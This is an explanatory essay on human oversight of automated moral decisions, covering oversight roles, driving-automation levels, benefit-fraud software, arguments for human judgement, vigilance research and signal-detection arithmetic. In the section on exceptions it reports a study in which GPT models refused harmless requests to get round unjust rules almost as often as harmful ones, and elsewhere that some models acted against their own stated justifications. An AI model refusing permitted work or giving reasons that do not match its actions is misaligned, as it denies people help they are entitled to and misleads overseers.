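# Human oversight of machine ethical decisions: when it is necessary and when it is a fiction

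## What a human in the loop is and what the person is supposed to do

Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person watch, approve or be able to stop what a machine does when somebody's rights, safety or livelihood depends on the result. Lawmakers often require it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that over forty US government policies call for some form of it. The arrangement is usually called a "human in the loop", a name that covers several quite different roles. The driver of a partly automated car, for example, can move through most of them within a few minutes.

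A woman is driving home on a motorway with the car's driver assistance switched on. The car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the van ahead while she watches the road. When the software detects that the next lane is moving faster, it shows an arrow on the display, but the car stays in its lane until she taps the indicator. Then the van stops suddenly, and the car's emergency brake activates before she has moved her foot.

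- For the lane change she is in the loop. The car does not change lanes unless she approves.
- For the steering and the distance she is on the loop. The car acts by itself, and she can take over.
- For the emergency stop she is out of the loop. It is over before she could have done anything about it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a similar car as an example and call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch. If the person does nothing, the machine waits in the first case and carries on in the second. So software that acts once somebody approves differs from software that allows a few seconds for a veto and then acts, even though the two may look much the same on a screen. Baum and Laux also count setting limits in advance (such as how early the emergency brake triggers) and reviewing the logs afterwards as on-the-loop control, though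 neither helps in the second before a crash.

Crootof and colleagues deliberately use "in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular automated decision, including people who monitor it. They apply the phrase whether or not the person is useful, because the law tends to do the same. The phrase comes from engineering. Early diagrams of remotely supervised robots showed a circuit in which information ran from sensors to a controller and instructions ran back, and a person could be part of that circuit. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that most decision systems have no such return path. They argue that the phrase lets a supplier suggest control without disclosing what the person can see, when they can step in, or whether stepping in changes anything.

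Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to people on the loop. One, talking about the energy industry, wanted to build confidence first and then "incrementally release the human".

### What counts as a machine ethical decision

A machine ethical decision is a machine's choice or recommendation that determines what happens to someone's interests or rights.

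Michigan's unemployment agency ran software called MIDAS that flagged claimants for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked. When no answer came, it began taking money from wages and tax refunds, without any person taking part. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of these fully automated findings to be wrong, compared with 44% of findings that involved a human reviewer. Review may not explain the whole difference, because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest. A 44% error rate is also too high for the process to be safe.

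A military system recommends a target, and a commander decides whether to attack it. A car's software determines whether to brake for a shape in the road.

None of these systems needs to reason about right and wrong, and most systems like them do no explicit moral reasoning. MIDAS flagged records, and a car's software estimates what is ahead and how far away it is. The ethical questions arise from what depends on the output, and also from settings that look purely technical. Crootof and colleagues mention software that searches photographs of skin for cancer. Tuning it to catch more cancers will typically make it flag more harmless spots too. Somebody has to choose that balance, and the choice determines which patients are harmed by its mistakes.

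Recommendations belong in the definition because a score can largely determine the decision before any person looks at it. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

### The four tasks of oversight

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, judge what would be right, intervene in time, and answer for the result. The first three tasks closely match the cycle in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), in which an overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and intervenes. Answering for the result works differently from the other three.

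To notice a failure, a person must have the relevant signs available, pick them out, and read them correctly. On the motorway, the sign may be something that fails to happen, such as when a lorry is standing still in the lane ahead and the car is not slowing down.

Next, the driver has to judge whether the car is about to brake a little late or is not going to brake at all. She may trust a car that has failed to detect the lorry, or swerve off a safe course. The second mistake is a wrongful override, in which a person replaces a correct machine decision with a wrong one. How much judgement the job takes depends on what the person is allowed to do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person who can only let the machine proceed or halt it from one who completes its work at the end and one who works with it throughout. In the paper's route-planning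 example, a driver may accept or reject a single route, pick one from a list, or shape the trip from the start. The paper also notes that stopping a machine can require only recognising an error, whereas correcting it requires the person to be about as good at the task as the machine is.

To intervene, a person needs authority, skill, time and a control that works. A reviewer who needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal may notice a problem and judge it correctly, yet still not change the outcome.

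These three tasks form a chain, and a little arithmetic shows what follows. The catch rate is the share of a machine's errors that the overseer notices and corrects. Write *n* for the share of errors the person notices, *j* for the share of those the person judges rightly, and *i* for the share of those the person then stops in time:

catch rate = *n* × *j* × *i*

If a person succeeds at each of the three steps 80% of the time (an invented figure), the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so someone who is fairly good at every step still misses nearly half the errors. If the success rate at any step is zero, the person catches no errors, however good they are at the other two. Oversight is then nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but the person could not in practice have changed the outcome. Oversight is nominal if the arrangement is one in which a step can be expected to fail,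 as when a driver has half a second to respond, but not if a capable driver lapses once.

This also explains why a required signature proves little. Baum and Laux describe a person who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without real judgement. That person is formally in the loop, since nothing happens without the click, but does not count as an overseer. Baum and Laux require an overseer to be prepared and positioned to monitor consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the risks "substantially", though they concede that it is hard to say how much is enough. By the same reasoning, someone who watches attentively all day and never touches the controls may be doing the job well, provided they would have stopped a bad output.

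An organisation can hold a person accountable for a result even if they noticed nothing wrong and had no power to stop it. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most serious danger of badly designed oversight, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The opposite problem, a harm for which nobody had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed, is called a responsibility gap.

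### Who drives, who watches and who takes over

The car industry has an agreed vocabulary for dividing this work. SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in a document called J3016. The official names below come from the 2021 version of that document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The plain descriptions draw on SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), and on *Levels of Automation*, a summary from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. The fallback is whoever has to cope when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

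| Level | What the system does | Who drives | Who monitors | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Warnings and momentary help, such as emergency braking | The person | The person | The person |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steering or speed | The person | The person | The person |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steering and speed together | The person | The person, constantly | The person |
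| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | All the driving, under limited conditions such as a traffic jam | The system | The system | The person, when the system requests it |
| 4, High Driving Automation | All the driving, within limits such as one city | The system | The system | The system |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | All the driving, everywhere | The system | The system | The system |

The woman on the motorway is at Level 2, where, according to SAE's chart, you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". This is still true with hands-free systems, such as the one covered in Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026). Audi had given up on Level 3 years earlier.

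At Level 2, the driver has to notice when the software fails, possibly with no warning. At Level 3, the software has to detect when it can no longer handle the driving and alert the driver, who was allowed to look away and now has to take over. This role is closer to being on call than to being a gate or a watcher. GM plans to sell an "eyes-off" system, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

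*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) distinguishes Level 4 from Level 3 by who is responsible for the fallback, not by driving skill, and requires a Level 4 vehicle to be able to reach a safe state with no human available. The passenger still picks the destination. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that by December 2026 a fully driverless service was already running on the Las Vegas Strip and robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents.

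A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the side street afterwards. The levels also define the roles the design expects people to perform, whatever they actually do, so you can learn from a level who should be watching the road but not whether anyone is. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control manages the speed still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

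### Nine reasons for putting a person there

Catching errors is only one reason to want a person involved. Crootof and colleagues set out nine roles, and say that their list is not complete:

- Corrective: fixing factual errors, countering bias, and adjusting a sound general answer to an unusual case, such as a patient who refuses blood transfusions.
- Resilience: taking over or shutting things down when the system breaks, as a pilot does when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive.
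- Justificatory: giving reasons to the people affected.
- Dignitary: sparing people the experience of being handled as an object by a machine.
- Accountability: being the one who is liable or to blame.
- Stand-in: serving as proof that somebody did something about the risks of automation.
- Friction: slowing the system down, for instance by having to approve each trade in a fast market.
- "Warm body": keeping a human job in existence.
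- Interface: helping users deal with the system, by entering their details or explaining the results.

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are mostly stand-ins, though they give no count. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a workshop by two researchers who concluded that only four roles prevent unfair harm: accuracy, resilience, dignity and friction. They set the others aside as legal or performative. They seem too strict in excluding the role of giving reasons, since someone who knows why a claim failed can contest it more effectively.

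What the person in the loop needs depends on their role. Someone there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone there to justify a decision needs to understand it but doesn't have to be able to change it. Someone there to absorb liability only has to be present. Elish and Hwang, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, call this last person a "liability sponge".

Trouble starts when one person holds several of these roles at once. A company may say that the driver of an automated truck is there to correct the software, while a union may want the driver there to save the job, and the manufacturer may find it convenient to have somebody to blame. Each can support the same rule for a different reason, but only the first reason obliges anyone to give the driver enough warning to act. The US road safety agency found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than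 one second before impact. That left the driver formally in control at the moment of the crash, with too little time to correct an error. Crootof and colleagues suggest that Tesla may have intended this. The timing alone does not establish intent, because software that has lost track of the situation might also switch off just then.

The conflict also arises in offices. Crootof and colleagues describe a clerk at a vehicle licensing counter who takes the public's complaints and can be blamed for the outcome, but has no power to change it and can only reply that the computer allows nothing else. A profession can also cite safety to protect its jobs, arguing that its members catch the machine's mistakes. Sometimes they do, but the argument draws attention away from the option of requiring a better machine.

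An AI agent is a program that carries out a long series of steps on a computer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user wants the task finished but is also the safety check on it, approving one request after another. Approving quickly gets the work done but defeats the purpose of asking for approval.

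## Arguments for keeping moral decisions with people

A mother of two receives a monthly benefit that depends on her income. The benefits office uses software that compares what claimants declare with what employers report, and it has found £1,900 in wages that she did not declare within the 30 days allowed. Under the rules, her payments stop. The file does not show that the money, which the software has counted as a new monthly wage, was a one-off payment that an old employer owed her. It also does not show that she missed the deadline because her younger child was in hospital.

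Five common arguments for human decision-making apply to this invented family's case, but they support different roles for people. A caseworker could decide every case before any money stops, an appeal officer could hear only the cases that claimants dispute, or people could write the rules and leave the rest to the software. Having a caseworker decide every case costs far more than the other options, so an argument that supports only an appeal officer can't justify it.

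### Exceptions and mercy

1. People write rules, and choose training data, from cases they have seen or can imagine.
2. Other cases will turn up in which following the rule does harm that nobody intended.
3. Recognising such a case takes judgement, which nobody can fully write down as another rule.
4. Therefore a person must be able to set the rule aside.

Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi (2023), in *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, call this judgement prudence, an idea they take from classical philosophy. Their example is a doctor who has a rule of being open with patients. Leaving out some details of a bad diagnosis might help an unusually fragile patient recover. The doctor may depart from the rule only if the values behind it justify doing so, and should consult colleagues and the family.

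Many people share the intuition. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 52% of participants who considered an AI making moral decisions mentioned that each case is unique, compared with 33% of those who considered an AI checking whether others had complied with moral rules. Stopping a benefit involves both. Comparing a declaration with a wage record is a compliance check, but somebody still has to decide what to do about a mother who declared late.

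Lazar (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, agrees that nobody can write a complete list of rules, but concludes that the machine itself must be able to recognise when a rule deserves an exception. So far, language models are weak at this. Lazar and two colleagues asked them for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, when helping would harm nobody. The GPT models refused these requests almost as often as requests that they were clearly right to refuse. Grok was willing to help with both kinds, and Claude and Gemini were better at telling them apart. Lazar blames the way companies train the models to behave, and thinks the models are capable of doing better.

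Human discretion has its own drawback, since an officer who is free to forgive this mother could also forgive only the claimants he likes.

A caseworker who read only the file would not learn about the hospital, so involving a person in every decision would help the parent only if that person also asked questions. An appeal would help if the officer could waive the deadline. If hospital stays kept coming up on appeal, the people who write the rules could add an exception. But a parent too overwhelmed to report her wages may also be too overwhelmed to appeal, and a phone call before the money stops would help her.

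### Being understood by whoever decides

1. Stopping a family's income can change their lives.
2. Respecting people, when you do something like that to them, includes grasping what it means to them.
3. Software can process information about hardship but cannot grasp it, because it has never needed or lost anything.
4. Therefore a person should make the decision.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports that many philosophers think moral judgement requires experience of joy and suffering, a view like the third premise. The argument is best known from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) lists disrespect for human dignity and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible among the main objections to these weapons.

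A critic can accept that software understands nothing and still deny that a person would do better. An officer with four minutes for each file may not understand much about the family concerned either. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, makes this argument about weapons. The paper compares an operator who targets a man in enemy uniform carrying a rocket launcher towards a base with one who sets a defence system to fire at anyone who meets the same description. Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two if the information is equally good.

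The first operator's one advantage is the chance to notice something the description left out, but that is the argument about exceptions again. Without it, the dignity argument claims only that people are owed a human decision even when the outcome would be exactly the same. Some claimants would agree, while others would care more about receiving the correct payment on time.

If the argument works, it requires a person to make every decision that goes against someone, and offering an appeal is not enough. It does not require a person for approvals, because few people feel degraded when a computer grants them a payment. A benefits office could let software grant benefits but leave decisions to withdraw them to caseworkers, who would need enough time to consider the family affected.

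### Reasons and a way to object

1. An authority that takes something from people owes them reasons that they can check and dispute.
2. Disputing a decision is pointless unless somebody listens who can change it.
3. Software may give an explanation that has little to do with how it reached the result, and it has no authority of its own to change the rule.
4. Therefore people must be available to give reasons and to reconsider.

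If a letter tells the mother that an employer reported a £1,900 payment on 3 May, she can reply that it was a one-off and send a payslip. She can do nothing with a letter that gives only a risk score of 87. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) criticises research on oversight for mostly studying the professional who uses the system, and says it should also examine whether the person affected can understand and question the decision.

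Language models complicate the third premise because they can produce reasons for almost anything. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning is hard to distinguish from rhetoric, particularly now that leading systems are more persuasive than expert human debaters. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that nearly all their answers used the language of advanced moral principles, regardless of model size. Some models chose actions that did not match their stated justifications.

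People also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. A simple program can show the exact rule and record it used, which many officials cannot do. So requiring reasons for a decision can favour using a simple program.

The demand for legitimacy is harder to meet with software. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program for advising doctors. To train it, a medical ethicist scored the possible responses to each case against four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and marked the right response. The program then worked out a procedure that fitted all those judgements. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice approximated the views of whoever had trained it. A patient could reasonably ask why that ethicist's views should govern their treatment.

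For the family, this requires an appeal officer who can restore the money, and identifiable people who chose the 30-day limit and can be pressed to change it, but it doesn't require anyone to read every case.

### A second check, and Stanislav Petrov

1. Every system makes mistakes.
2. A person who knows different things, and fails in different ways, will notice some of them.
3. Preventing those mistakes is worth the delay and the new mistakes that the person adds.
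4. Therefore a person should check the machine.

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. His job was to alert the leadership if the data showed an attack. Petrov judged that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. His check was useful because it relied on knowledge from outside the system.

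Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) points out that Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas automated systems now act in milliseconds, and argues that someone today would probably not have the power to override the machine. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (2026) lists three things a person needs to control a weapon: understanding, time and the capacity to intervene. Petrov had all three, but a targeting system that produces more options than anyone can consider leaves its operator without enough time, even if the operator understands the system perfectly.

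Petrov's story is also famous because it ended well, and one success can't tell you how often people catch errors or how often they spoil correct decisions. If a machine gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, a reviewer with a catch rate of *c* who wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct decisions reduces the total number of errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose a machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches half its errors but overturns 3% of its correct decisions (all invented figures). In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 25 errors and introduces about 28, so there would be slightly fewer errors without the review.

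That calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Wrongly reporting an attack in 1983 could have started a nuclear war. The family may lose their home if their benefit is wrongly stopped, while wrongly continuing it costs the office some money it may be able to recover. A reviewer who can block benefit withdrawals but can't start them will add only the less harmful kind of mistake.

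The reviewer also needs a source that the software lacks. A caseworker looking at the same wage record would probably misread the £1,900 too, but one who rang the employer would not. By this argument, a decision needs a check before it takes effect if the harm is hard to undo, but an appeal may be enough if back payments can fully repair it. The check doesn't always have to be human. A second program that looked for one-off payments would have caught this error.

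### Staying in practice

1. Moral judgement is partly a skill, and skills fade without practice.
2. People who leave moral decisions to software get less practice.
3. Somebody will still have to write the rules, hear the appeals and notice when the software goes wrong.
4. Therefore people should go on making some moral decisions themselves.

The evidence that people lose moral skill when machines make moral decisions for them is mostly indirect. Some professionals lose skills when a machine takes over their work, but moral judgement may not decline in the way that the ability to read scans does. Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) show people moving towards a machine's moral view. One participant had considered an act "categorically wrong" until the AI described the situation as ambiguous. However, changing your mind after hearing an argument is not a loss of skill, and it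 can show good moral judgement.

A more specific worry is that many people will rely on the same adviser. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the total outcome and less to individual rights. If users adopt the advice and later models learn from what those users write, the shift could reinforce itself. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) quotes the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that it is easier to act as if you were more intelligent, with AI's help, than to become more intelligent. It may also be easier to act as if you were wiser than to become wiser.

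But it would be wrong to give this family a worse decision so that a caseworker could stay in practice. Staff can practise in other ways, such as the group exercises Scantamburlo and colleagues propose, in which they agree on their values, derive a rule from a case, and then look for a case in which the rule would do harm. The argument therefore supports training and a steady supply of real appeals for some officers, but it gives no reason to involve a person in every decision.

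### The record of judges and soldiers

All five arguments are weaker if people decide badly. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this general case for machines the "Awful Human Argument". They consider it far too optimistic about machines, but the evidence about how people decide is still troubling.

Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors published the best-known study in 2018, on bail in New York City. Judges there decide whether to release defendants before trial, largely by predicting whether they will return to court. The researchers trained a model to make the same prediction from past records. They couldn't know what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they made use of differences in how strict judges are. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, then compared the additional people that stricter judges jailed with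 the people the model would have jailed.

In simulations, using the model could have cut failures to return to court by up to 25% with the same number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% with no increase in failures. A second model, built only to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. So whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, whether mood or a defendant's manner in court, tended to make their predictions worse.

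This is a serious problem for the argument about exceptions, which relies on people seeing what the record misses. The judges had information the model lacked, but it didn't help them. Still, bail is unusual because so much of the legal question is a prediction. Forecasting missed court dates doesn't settle how much risk justifies jailing somebody, or whether a defendant's children should count. Deciding whether to forgive a late declaration is even less a matter of prediction.

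Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge, or because they see what they expect to see. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is more certain. Arkin also proposed software that would block any attack the laws of war forbid. But his case depends on the machine being able to tell whether someone is surrendering, and being free of anger does not help it do that.

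Davidovic doubts the human control that is supposed to make such weapons acceptable. Some systems work faster than people can follow, so adding a person could make them less safe. Control can also be illusory when there is plenty of time. Davidovic describes CODE, a US project for groups of drones, in which an operator draws the search area, confirms each target and approves the attack. These steps may not be three separate safeguards, because developers test such systems with operators in place and, if the operators hesitate over correct recommendations, change the display or the training until they agree. Davidovic imagines a screen whose flashing lights make operators distrust good recommendations, so the developers remove the lights. After enough of these changes, an operator's agreement may mostly reflect how well the developers have removed reasons to disagree.

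This seems right about tests that reward only agreement. But if a developer also included wrong recommendations and adjusted the display until operators rejected them, the same process would strengthen human control. Davidovic wants whatever works best in practice, and accepts that this may mean not using AI at all in some weapons. She does not conclude that weapons should operate without human oversight.

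### Being rated well and being right

Several studies have found that people like AI moral advice at least as much as human advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by university undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

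*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) made a tougher comparison, between GPT-4o's advice and that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

To try to rule out some obvious explanations, Meincke and colleagues chose 20 dilemmas published after the model's release and gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. Their raters included laypeople, MBA students and an expert panel of clergy and academics. When raters saw both answers without labels, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but the panel was so small that this could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 72.6% of participants preferred a human adviser before seeing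 any advice. When they saw both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's with labels and 46.3% preferred it without.

These results measure what people find useful or convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. People's ratings also depend on who they think is speaking. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants agreed more with justifications they believed came from a human, whatever the real source. High ratings also don't necessarily change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants judged AI advisers more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but their donations did not differ whether they had talked to an AI, a human, or nobody.

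To find out whether a model is right, researchers have to look at its reasoning. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind on a plan for such tests, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence in an interview with the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). Performance is producing acceptable answers, and competence is producing them because of the considerations that matter. One way to tell them apart is to change a morally irrelevant detail and see whether the answer changes. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

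Newer results are more favourable to the models. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) splits moral competence into five parts, including spotting the relevant features of a case and recognising when information is missing. Lazar, one of the team, reports that blinded judges rated the models at least as highly as people, but that the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail. In a later test with 1,000 cases, irrelevant detail made little difference to which moral features the models picked out.

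In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test that scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers. Leading models had met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria, but they had been asked to discuss each case, whereas the philosophers had been asked to write criteria. When Zhu and Lazar gave three leading models the philosophers' task, the models' criteria covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standard. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score from 71% to 89%.

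This is good evidence that models can identify which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well, partly because another language model did the marking. A very small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than the far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so listing considerations may be easier than weighing them. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

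These tests also start from a written case. Lazar has argued that by the time someone has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words, they have already picked out most of what matters. A good model would probably recognise that a child in hospital excuses a late declaration, but the benefits software never received that information.

### Which decisions to hand over

Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, thinks that the debate about where to put the person starts too late. The first step should be to decide what machines may decide at all. Robbins sorts their outputs into three kinds:

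- Descriptive: there is a man with a black bag, and he is indoors.
- Thick evaluative, which mixes description with a value judgement: the man is suspicious.
- Thin evaluative, which is a value judgement alone: the man is bad.

Robbins would allow machines to produce only descriptive outputs. A camera system could report that someone is alone and loitering, and a person would decide whether that was suspicious. Otherwise the machine determines which facts count against people, perhaps without anyone knowing what those facts are.

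*What machines shouldn't do* (2025), also by Robbins, gives four reasons: nobody can measure how accurate a machine's evaluations are, machines lack the moral agency to make them, machines should not be in a position to change our values, and current AI cannot provide the considerations that would justify an evaluation. Zhu and Lazar's results count against the last reason, since models can list such considerations very well, but a narrower version still holds if the listed considerations did not produce the answer.

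The line between description and evaluation is also harder to draw than Robbins suggests. The word "loitering" already expresses some disapproval, and people wouldn't normally use it for a man waiting for his wife. Numerical measures can also contain value judgments that are hard to see. Ji notes that automated systems replace need with a predicted cost and merit with a score, and somebody had to choose those substitutes.

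Robbins's rule does not depend on how much is at stake. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* reaches a similar view, that what matters is the structure of the choice and the values involved. This fits the benefits office quite well. Its software could report that an employer paid the mother £1,900 on 3 May and that she had not declared it after 30 days, but not that she was dishonest. A caseworker would decide whether the hospital stay was a good excuse. When her elder child grows up, the software could end that child's part of the benefit on its own.

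## Why people watching a reliable machine miss its failures

An overseer has to notice a mistake to correct it, and the more reliable the machine is, the harder its mistakes are to notice. Attention fades over a long watch, and people learn from experience to expect that nothing is wrong.

### The radar operators and the clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

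Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in steps, and asked them to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline usually happens in the first 20 to 35 minutes.

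*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, notes that Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break, or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

The review also reproduces results from three early laboratories. In one, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85% to about 75% over the session. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%. Signals came about 30 times an hour, or once every two minutes. Automated steering that failed that often would not sell, so a driver supervising a car on the market has far less to keep her alert.

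### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge applied this research to automated factories and power plants. She argued that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. That cutoff is too sharp, because people in the experiments got worse gradually and still caught many signals after two hours, but most of her argument doesn't depend on a precise limit.

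Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge pointed out that automation makes both jobs harder.

A skilled operator can change a setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again by the time it fails. The operator also needs more skill than usual at that moment, because something is wrong with the plant. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

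An alarm can alert operators to a fault, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log so they would pay attention, but people can copy down readings without taking them in. Good automation can also hide a fault. If a pipe starts to leak, for example, a controller may keep opening a valve to make up for it, and the readings will look normal until the valve can't open any further.

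Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in replacing people with a computer because it makes better decisions, then asking them to check those decisions. They can't follow its calculations in real time, so they can judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Lisanne Bainbridge's last irony in "Ironies of Automation" is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. The first people to supervise automated plants had run them by hand, and she worried that later generations would lack those skills. Drivers who have used assistance since their first lesson may likewise lack the skills to drive without it.

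### Why a careful observer lets rare failures through

Even an overseer who never gets tired or distracted will miss most failures if the failures are rare enough and hard enough to distinguish from normal operation. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, explains why. It distinguishes between a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a failure from a normal case, and their threshold, or criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report a failure.

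Suppose each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence, *x*, that the machine has failed. *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for normal cases and on *d′* for failures. If *d′* is 2, the curves overlap, so some normal cases give more evidence of failure than some real failures do, and no threshold can separate the two perfectly.

Let *p* be the share of cases that are failures. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the overseer should flag a case whenever it is more likely to be a failure than not. The evidence *x* is e^(*d′x* − *d′*²/2) times as likely to come from a failure as from a normal case, and this ratio has to outweigh the odds against a failure, (1 − *p*)/*p*. Taking logarithms gives the ideal rule, which is to flag a case when:

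*x* > *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d′*

If a false alarm and a miss are not equally bad, the rule multiplies (1 − *p*)/*p* by the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. The table shows the rule applied to 10,000 cases.

| Situation | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of cases are failures, equal costs, *d′* = 2 | 1.00 | 4,207 of 5,000 (84%) | 793 |
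| 1% are failures, equal costs, *d′* = 2 | 3.30 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 |
| 1% are failures, a miss is 99 times as costly, *d′* = 2 | 1.00 | 84 of 100 (84%) | 1,571 |
| 1% are failures, equal costs, *d′* = 3 | 3.03 | 49 of 100 (49%) | 12 |

In the first two rows, the overseer sees equally well and tries equally hard, yet the catch rate falls from 84% to 10%. It falls because the overseer demands stronger evidence in the second situation, not because of carelessness. Demanding strong evidence there leads to about 95 mistakes, nearly all of them misses, while keeping the old threshold of 1 would lead to almost 1,600, nearly all of them false alarms.

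Treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad is unrealistic when a miss could kill somebody. In the third row a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which exactly cancels the odds of 99 to 1 against a failure. The threshold returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%, but the overseer now raises about 19 false alarms for every failure caught. If each miss counts as 99 false alarms, the total is still much lower, at about 3,100 compared with 8,900 for the stricter threshold. The lower threshold may be hard to sustain, though. If the overseer acts on each alarm, the false ones become wrongful overrides, and a driver who brakes for one harmless situation in six endangers the car behind. Colleagues may also stop listening to a reviewer whose objections are wrong 95% of the time.

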